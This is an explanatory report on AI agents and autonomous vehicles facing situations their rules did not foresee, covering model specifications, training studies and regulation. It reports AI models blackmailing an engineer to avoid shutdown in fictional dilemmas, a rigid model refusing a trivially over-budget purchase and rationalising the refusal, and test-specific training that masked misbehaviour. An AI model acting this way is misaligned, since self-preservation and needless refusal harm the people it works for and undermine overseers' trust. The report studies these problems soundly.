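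The table's comparison with GPT-4o is rougher than it looks, because OpenAI's platform rejected some of the training data and the rows cover different sets of scenarios. All 13 models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be less rigid.

The participants may not always have been right. Nearly four in five immediately gave food stamps to a family whose income was a dollar over the limit. That is kind, but a real welfare officer may have no authority to do it, and the participants faced no supervisor. The experiment also accepted only "yes" or "no" as answers. Someone in a shop could text the friend, and an agent that did so would have handled the case better than one that bought the flour or went home without it.

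Participants were also told that the shirt had arrived torn, whereas a customer-service agent usually has only the customer's word for it.

### Making instructions less ambiguous

Some disagreements about exceptions are disagreements about what the rule means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that legal systems have ways to handle ambiguity both when people write rules and when they apply them, and that the usual methods of training AI lack both. It tries a remedy for each stage. At the writing stage, it revises rules repeatedly until models apply them more consistently, much as an agency revises its regulations. At the application stage, it gives the model instructions based on the canons that judges use to interpret statutes.

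A canon is a rule of thumb for reading legal texts. Under one canon, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those already listed. COLREG's list of causes of restricted visibility ends with "any other similar causes", which under this canon might include smoke, because it resembles fog, but not a broken window on the bridge.

Both remedies showed "initial promise", according to the paper. The second is limited because canons often conflict. In 1950 the American law professor Karl Llewellyn set out pairs of canons that pointed in opposite directions, so an interpreter still has to decide which to apply. A consistent reading can also be wrong. In Cao's study of airline policies, three models consistently read a compensation clause in a way that the official answer rejected. Rewriting the clause would have fixed that, but someone would first have had to notice that it had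 two readings.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document describing how their models should behave, and both revised theirs in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model had trouble applying the company's earlier guidelines to new situations.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and explains the reasons for the rules it does include. Where the text is unclear, it asks the model to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its wording, its explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions. If a business using the model has given no instruction about a request, the model should usually help if that fits the spirit of the business's other instructions. For example, a model set up to answer questions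 about one piece of software can help with a general programming question. The constitution also asks the model to strongly prefer conventional, expected behaviour, which limits how inventive it should be when it fills a gap.

A short list of *hard constraints*, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons, is exempt from this weighing. If someone presents a persuasive argument for violating one, the model may admit that the argument is interesting but should still refuse. Refusing always satisfies every hard constraint, so the model never has to choose between two forbidden actions, as a ship may have to under COLREG. Refusing may still go against the constitution's other aims, since being unhelpful has downsides too.

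OpenAI's revised Model Spec puts more weight on what the people in charge of the model want. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct an application within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A new part on context covers how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people want. Under the Spec, models should also follow relevant social norms by default.

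This is close to Aristotle's equity, with the user as the lawmaker. The model tries to do what the user would have wanted if they had thought of the case, and for the flour that almost certainly means buying it. OpenAI is warier of letting a model fill gaps from its own idea of the general good. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the October revision, explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. The Spec's opening statement of aims should still help when it is unclear how to apply the rest.

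The two approaches will often recommend the same action, and both leave hard cases open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do when those considerations conflict. The criticism is useful because a model could reason by analogy from the examples, and easy cases give it little information about where a boundary lies. Publishing a document also doesn't make a model follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

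### Whether taught reasons carry over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a model taught the reasons behind its rules can act on them in situations unlike anything in its training. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers compared several ways to stop this by measuring the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests.

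| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that explained material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising people on *their* dilemmas | about 1% |

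In the conversations in the last row, a human faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the training changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. This training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of explained examples. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate rose back to 19 per cent.

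In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests was less reliable, because it improved scores on the tests but not on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

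Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey stated that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training carried over badly. Some less obvious kinds did better, but the researchers tested mostly small and medium-sized models on a limited set of dilemmas, and they don't fully understand why the methods work. Lindsey's account is a general judgement about a company's experience, made seven months later and with newer models, so it is a good reason not to assume that those successes are typical. Together, the accounts suggest that teaching reasons works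 better than teaching examples alone, but that nobody can yet count on it in a situation they haven't tested.

The blackmail tests also measure something narrower than skill at filling gaps. Blackmail is clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards, so the model had to apply a known answer in an unfamiliar setting. In the cases of the surgeon at the hospital lane and the container ship between a tanker and a ferry, the difficulty is finding the answer. The flour experiment comes closer to these cases, since the trained models had to judge how much each violation mattered, but its scenarios were short and its facts were certain.

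### Judgement or firm rules

An agent that never makes exceptions will sometimes be absurd, as the models were about the flour. But firm rules have advantages that would remain however good the agent's judgement became.

People can predict what an agent with a firm limit will do. The friend who said $10 knows the trip will cost no more than that. If the agent treats $10.01 as close enough, it is hard to see why $10.02 isn't, and the friend can no longer tell where the limit is. People refuse more often as the excess grows, which is sensible but still leaves the limit unclear.

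Firm rules are also easier to check. An engineer can verify in one line of code that an agent never spends more than $10. To check its judgement, the engineer would have to sample many purchases and decide which were reasonable. Reading the agent's explanations would be of limited help, because GPT-4o easily found a reason for the same refusal in every ethical theory. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an inspector may have less to read.

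The strongest practical argument for firm rules is that people who know an agent accepts good reasons can give it false ones. If robotaxis may use the hospital lane for surgeons on urgent calls, some passengers will falsely claim to be surgeons.

Suppose 100 customers ask a shop to take back shirts that its policy excludes. Thirty have a fair claim. Refusing a fair claim costs the shop $40 in lost business, and granting an unfair one costs $20. An agent with decent judgement grants 24 of the 30 fair claims and 7 of the 70 others, which saves the shop $960 and costs it $140 compared with refusing everyone. Then people learn what to write to persuade the agent. Another 300 apply without a fair claim, and the agent refunds half of them, at a cost of $3,000. The shop would have done better with the rigid policy, even though the agent judges fair claims as well as before.

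The constitution gives similar reasons for its hard constraints. It says firm rules suit situations where a mistake would be very serious, where judgement may not be robust, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. DiSorbo and colleagues also accept that strict compliance may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people.

The flour case has none of these features. The agent can lose at most a cent, the friend can easily complain, and shops don't set their prices to trick one agent into overspending by a cent. Judgement is better here, and the agent can tell the friend what it did in a message. A firm limit is safer for a payment to a stranger who has just explained why the usual limit shouldn't apply, even if the explanation is true.

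## How regulators can require and test sensible behaviour

Someone who sends an AI agent to buy flour can decide for themselves how much judgement to allow it. A driverless car also puts strangers at risk, so a regulator usually has to decide whether it may use public roads before anyone knows which unforeseen situations it will meet. The regulator needs a requirement that still applies in those situations and a way to check that the car can meet it.

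### Rules, targets and human benchmarks

Regulators can write specific rules for a machine's behaviour, set a target for its results, or use a skilled human as the benchmark. The examples in this table are invented.

| Requirement | Example | What it asks of a car behind a parked van, beside a solid line |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rules | "Pass an obstruction if the centre line is broken" | Nothing, because no rule applies |
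| Outcome target | "Half as many injuries per mile as human drivers" | Nothing in particular, as long as the fleet's total stays low |
| Human benchmark | "Drive as a careful and competent person would" | Whatever such a driver would do there |

Specific rules are the easiest to test. A Chinese method for checking whether automated cars obey traffic law divides driving into 12 core tasks and applies 398 criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. If a car fails one of these criteria, the reason is clear. But a list sets no requirements for situations it leaves out, and conflicts between the entries in a long list can be hard to spot. An examiner looking for them here would have to consider all 79,003 pairs of criteria.

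An outcome target covers unforeseen situations, because an injury counts against the fleet whatever caused it. But such situations are rare, so they hardly affect the total. A company whose cars drove very well on ordinary streets but badly around fires could still meet its target. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation on safety principles, gives other reasons for not setting a numerical target. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, safety varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records have been unreliable. The figures would also arrive only after the cars were on the road.

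The human benchmark sets a standard for the car in every situation, since a court can always consider what a competent driver would have done. Deciding what that driver would have done is harder, and experienced ships' masters disagreed when Salter gave them the same scenario. The benchmark may also be too low for a machine that can react faster than any person, which is a good reason to treat it as a minimum.

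Britain's Law Commissions considered two alternatives to the standard of a careful and competent driver: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average driver is the lowest of the three standards, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later consultation, 56 per cent supported the careful and competent standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

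### The United Nations regulations

The global rules that a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026 consist of two parallel regulations that both use the human benchmark. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the regulations have different legal effects because they belong to different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. It is not yet in force, but under the UN notice of 30 July it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, and it takes effect on adoption. Members that apply it will recognise each other's approvals.

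Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a second group of countries, including the United States, Canada and China, and each decides how much of it to put into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that a country that can't adopt it must explain why in writing. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley predicted that the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. One obstacle is presumably that American vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, and "competent and careful" is hard to express that way. China planned a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), so it would combine the benchmark with specific rules.

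The regulations set few numerical limits. Sidley quotes clauses from the January draft requiring that a system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. These clauses apply to unforeseen events as well as familiar ones because they don't depend on a list of causes. But they don't specify how engineers should handle a particular event.

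Sandhu and colleagues report that cars must also comply with traffic law. If a car can miss a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line, the duty to avoid a collision conflicts with the duty to obey traffic law. The manufacturer has to decide before the car goes on sale which duty takes priority, and then persuade an authority that the decision is reasonable.

General requirements also use terms that do not settle every case. In May 2026 a group called Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some experts then asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts left the matter for a later meeting. A careful human driver brakes for a dog and ignores a moth without needing a definition, but an engineer has to decide which animals the car should respond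 to, perhaps based on their size or on how much a collision would endanger people.

Officials are writing guidance to go with the regulations. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* lists instructions that police and other road-safety staff might give a car, such as to pull over, give way, move out of the way or avoid a certain road. The instructions could come through lights, sirens, signs or recorded messages. A manufacturer could meet the requirement by having remote staff step in, or by letting the officer drive the car. Those options help when a car can't interpret an unusual gesture, provided the remote staff aren't busy with hundreds of other cars.

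The framework also assumes that a car's software will not change its behaviour by learning on the road, a condition that Porathe expected ship regulators to impose too. This keeps the system in use identical to the approved one, so the tests remain relevant.

### Britain's ten principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The draft of June 2026 sets the standard at "equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers" and contains ten principles, under which self-driving vehicles should:

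1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times, including during unexpected events
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones
8. interact safely with emergency services
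9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the place where they operate

The British principles are not ranked. A car that crosses a solid line to avoid a pedestrian follows the third principle but departs from the first. This matters less than it would in Ethan's ethical policy, because the British principles are addressed to a minister, who must have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The minister can weigh them against each other with ample time and evidence. But the principles don't give the car the method it needs for choosing between them.

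The ninth principle, that a car should know its limits and have a strategy for approaching them, comes closest to a rule for recognising trouble. Like a monitor of the operational design domain, it would miss the delivery van, because that situation is within the car's limits. The second principle mentions unexpected events, but only in connection with keeping control of the vehicle, so it does not cover a car that remains stable but pulls out in front of an ambulance.

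The UK government left three principles it had considered out of its draft. It regards the ability to drive without human monitoring as implicit, and wants to deal with cyber security and explainability elsewhere. It expects other parts of the regulatory system to cover seat belts, passengers' wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigators and the sharing of lessons. The draft also doesn't cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person.

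Explainability is the most important of these omissions for unforeseen situations. A minister can approve a car without knowing how it reasons if it behaves well enough in tests, but after a bad decision in an unfamiliar situation, investigators will need a record of what the car detected and which options it rejected. The omission does no harm if another part of the regulatory system requires such a record.

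### The safety of a conventional ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) drafted the MASS Code so that it could later become mandatory. Under the code, autonomous ships should be as safe as conventional ones. In December 2024, the IMO's safety committee agreed on a timetable for a mandatory version, with work starting in 2028, adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032. The Maritime Executive's statement that the code could become mandatory in 2028 therefore looks optimistic.

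Governments can already use the Code to certify ships. Before a ship gets its MASS Safety Certificate, surveyors inspect and test its autonomous functions and its connection to any control centre ashore. A record kept with the certificate includes a "regulatory gap analysis". This presumably identifies existing rules that don't fit the ship, such as those that assume a crew, rather than situations at sea that no rule covers.

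An autonomous ship that is as safe as a conventional one should also take the precautions that good seamanship requires, but the evidence for its certificate may not show that it will. The Code aims to allow solutions that are demonstrably safe "under all defined conditions", and those conditions do not include situations that nobody foresaw.

### Starting from a human licence

Fisher and colleagues propose a method for turning the human benchmark into requirements. It starts with what authorities demand of people before licensing them, adds the abilities that nobody tests because people have them anyway, then sets out when the machine may justifiably depart from a rule, and finally deals with its interface with people. Applied to a British driving licence, it might look like this:

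| Step | For a learner driver | A matching requirement for a car |
|---|---|---|
| What the licence tests | Reading a number plate at 20 metres, knowing the rules, spotting hazards on video, driving on the road | Equivalent tests of sensors, rules and driving |
| What nobody tests | Realising that the car has hit a person | After any collision, establish what the car hit before moving |
| Justified departures | Swerving across a solid line to avoid a pedestrian | Stated conditions for leaving the lane |
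| Interface | Understanding a police officer's wave, calling for help | Responding to hand signals, alerting remote staff |

The second step is the most valuable, because it involves looking for what everyone takes for granted, but it is also the hardest to complete. The requirement about collisions is easy to write now, but few people would have thought of it before the Cruise accident. A regulator could search accident reports for things a person would obviously have done, and ask people from outside the trade to question the requirements, though neither would show that the list was complete.

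The British driving test also relies on the fact that people who handle some situations sensibly usually handle others well too, so a practical part of about 40 minutes is long enough. An examiner who sees a learner deal sensibly with a roundabout and a cyclist can be fairly sure that the same person would recognise a flood. This doesn't hold for software, which can handle ten thousand roundabouts perfectly and then drive into floodwater. A regulator that gave software the same test would therefore learn much less from a pass.

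In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which examines drivers, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles, have turned the framework that driving examiners use into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. The agencies will first use these competencies to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes. The UK government expects the competencies to help later with full authorisation.

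The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has been considering a more demanding comparison for systems that keep a car in its lane. The careful and competent driver in this comparison is someone good enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the agency that runs Dutch driving tests. RDW compares the car's behaviour with that driver's in several categories.

The British approach mainly identifies which behaviours to examine, and the Dutch approach sets how good the comparison driver should be. A regulator could use both. The Dutch benchmark is more useful in an unforeseen situation, because the authority can find people who meet it, show them the scene and ask what they would do. If eight out of ten would wait behind the van, pulling out would need a good justification. A list of competencies helps an examiner less when the situation fits none of its headings. But driving experts may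 disagree as much as Salter's masters did, and their skill at ordinary driving is weak evidence that they would be right about a situation none of them had seen.

The proposed UN guidance would let manufacturers compare the car with a reference driver, examine its behaviours, or do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. No approach would be presumed better, but manufacturers would have to explain how they applied the standard. Two companies could therefore satisfy the same regulation with different ideas of a competent driver, and an authority would have to judge each on its merits.

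### What 3,000 successful trials show

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a car makes a dangerous choice in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A car that fails one trial in 1,000, on average, has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. So if a car gets through about 3,000 trials without a failure, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95 per cent confidence is three divided by the maximum failure rate the regulator will accept.

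A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700. Even a car that fails only once in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the rate the regulator allows, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

Measuring rare harms takes far more evidence. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its cars had a lower death rate. It would have to start again after any major change to the software, unless it could show that the old results still applied.

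Simulation makes it practical to run 3,000 trials, and the UN regulations combine it with tests on tracks and public roads. Sidley notes that manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible. If a simulated flood looks like grey paint to a vehicle's camera, the trial may reveal little about how the vehicle would behave in a real flood.

A larger problem is that the result applies only to cases like those in the sample. Suppose, as in the earlier example of false alarms, that the rules fail to cover one minute of driving in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 minutes then has a 74 per cent chance of containing no uncovered minute. A car that cannot handle such situations could therefore easily pass.

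Testers could instead write 3,000 unusual scenarios. A perfect score would show that the car can handle the kinds of oddity testers think of, which is useful, but that range may be narrow. If 2,900 of the scenarios are variations on a blocked lane, the test covers far fewer than 3,000 kinds of situation.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

A company can use its own records to estimate how often its cars will meet something new. Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 unusual events, and staff have sorted them into kinds, such as "sofa in the road" or "parade". Some kinds have occurred many times, but 120 have occurred only once.

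The statistician I. J. Good published a suitable method in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's from their wartime codebreaking. If *N* is the number of events and *n*₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ *n*₁ / *N* = 120 / 2,000 = 6%.

To see why, we can remove one event from the log at random and treat it as if it hadn't happened yet. It would be new only if the log contains no other event of its kind, and the chance of picking such an event is 120 in 2,000.

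If a fleet of 1,000 cars meets about 60 unusual events a day, three or four of them, or about 6 per cent, will be of a kind it has never met. A regulator could ask the company for this percentage every few months. If it falls to 1 per cent, the cars are running out of new kinds of event to meet. If it stays at 6, they will have to keep coping with new kinds however long they have been on the road.

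The estimate depends on how staff sort the events. If they record a cow, a llama and an escaped ostrich as three kinds, they will have more one-off events than if they record all three as "large animal". Staff should therefore sort events by how the car has to respond. The method also assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones, so it is a poor guide to the first winter in a snowy city. It also leaves out events that the car didn't detect. For example, a car may pull out in front of an ambulance and log nothing unusual.

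The one-off events are also useful for testing. Developers normally use everything in the log to improve their software, so they can't then use the log to test how the software handles something new. An independent examiner could instead hold back the 120 one-off events, and anything closely resembling them, from developers and test the software on them. These *held-out scenarios* are probably the best available stand-in for kinds of event that nobody has seen, since each was new to the fleet when it happened.

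If the car handled all 120 well, the examiner could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on such events was below about 2.5 per cent, which is a much weaker limit than one in 1,000. Given the 6 per cent estimate, up to about one unusual event in 670 could be both new and badly handled. At that rate, the fleet of 1,000 cars would meet one about every 11 days.

Examiners can't use the same held-out scenarios for long. Each time a company learns that its car has failed, it learns something about the test, and after enough attempts it will have fitted the software to those scenarios. Examiners can replace them with new events from the fleet, although a company that chooses which events to pass on would have some control over its own test.

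### Safety cases and monitoring in service

The UN regulations rely more on a *safety case* than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk on certain streets. Below it come narrower claims, and each needs its own evidence. A claim about situations the rules don't cover might depend on these:

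- the car detects most of them, as trials with held-out scenarios show
- when it detects one, it can nearly always stop without blocking anyone, as tests on those streets show
- remote staff answer within a minute even when many cars call at once, as a drill with the whole fleet shows
- the company will notice and correct whatever these measures miss

This arrangement lets a critic find the weak step. Before the San Francisco power cut, for example, a reviewer could have asked Waymo for the evidence behind the third claim. A test of one car at one dark junction would not have been enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises another proposal, that each case should be tailored to the system and its operating conditions, and assessed on its own merits. This would make it harder for a company to use an argument written for a quiet suburb to support driving in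 a crowded city.

Safety cases can also become a way to justify a decision that somebody has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed shortly before, had missed the danger, partly because those who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be "safe anyway". It is tempting to assume the same of a fleet that has driven millions of miles. An authority can reduce this temptation by paying someone to argue that the fleet is unsafe, though this takes staff who understand the technology as well as the manufacturer does.

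The last claim in the list depends on in-service monitoring. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the UN framework requires vehicles to record data about their driving. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety figures every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. Authorities must also be able to rely on a means of shutting vehicles down remotely.

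Monitoring can reveal problems that no test covered. Waymo learned from its own count of incidents in closed freeway lanes that its June recall had not been enough. But people outside the car bear some of the risk while the company learns. Reports may also miss failures that don't involve a collision, such as a car delaying a fire engine for three minutes. Much of what happened during the power cut was revealed by the city's records rather than the cars', so regulators should also collect reports from firefighters, police and bus drivers.

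Officials also have to decide what counts as a failure. One proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have removed "collision" as an example of failing to meet the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or somebody else's fault. That is true, but the manufacturer should not be the only one to decide which. It would be safer to report every collision and argue about fault afterwards.

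Much about how to require and test sensible behaviour remains unsettled. Regulators and manufacturers held their first workshop on applying the UN regulations on 15 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The workshop is meant to produce recommendations and amendments as both groups gain experience.

### Who answers for a bad choice

Under Britain's 2024 Act, a person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The company that obtained the car's authorisation is responsible for keeping the car up to standard. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for problems on the journey. The regulator will be able to demand data and impose sanctions, and a company that hides safety information may be committing a crime. The full scheme is not yet in operation.

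An injured person can claim from the car's insurer under an earlier Act, passed in 2018. They must show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but they don't have to prove that its software chose badly. This spares them an argument about what a competent driver would have done in a situation no driver had met. After paying the claim, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

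In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, state law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV. The notice is more like a report than a fine, but the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

A Californian injured by a self-driving car can sue for negligence or argue that the car was a defective product. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a product's design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The first test concerns how the car behaved and the second concerns the design as a whole, and they could lead to different results for the same crash. For example, a passenger would not expect a car to drag someone along the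 road, even if the software that made it pull over prevented other injuries.

Courts and regulators could also judge a car by the record of its whole fleet. The UK government cites research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles, in which its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Suppose a fleet seriously injures 15 people over a distance in which human drivers would have injured 100, and a careful driver would have avoided 5 of those 15 injuries. Banning the fleet because of the 5 would lead to 85 more injuries if people drove instead. But the good record does not justify denying those 5 people compensation or leaving the fault in the software. Regulators should therefore give most weight to the record when deciding whether the cars may stay on the road, while courts should give most weight to the car's conduct when deciding whether a victim has been wronged.

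The reasons for a car's behaviour matter most to the engineers who have to correct its faults, because a wrong speed limit in memory needs a different fix from a decision to speed. A regulator might also treat a company more severely if it had deliberately programmed its cars to speed for convenience.

A system's reasons are a less reliable defence. A language model can produce a respectable argument for a choice it would have made anyway, as GPT-4o did when it refused to buy the flour. Even an accurate log may show only that the system reasoned well from a false belief. A court that judged the Cruise car only by its reasons would have excused it for dragging the woman, because its software had wrongly recorded a side impact, and pulling over after a side impact would have been sensible.
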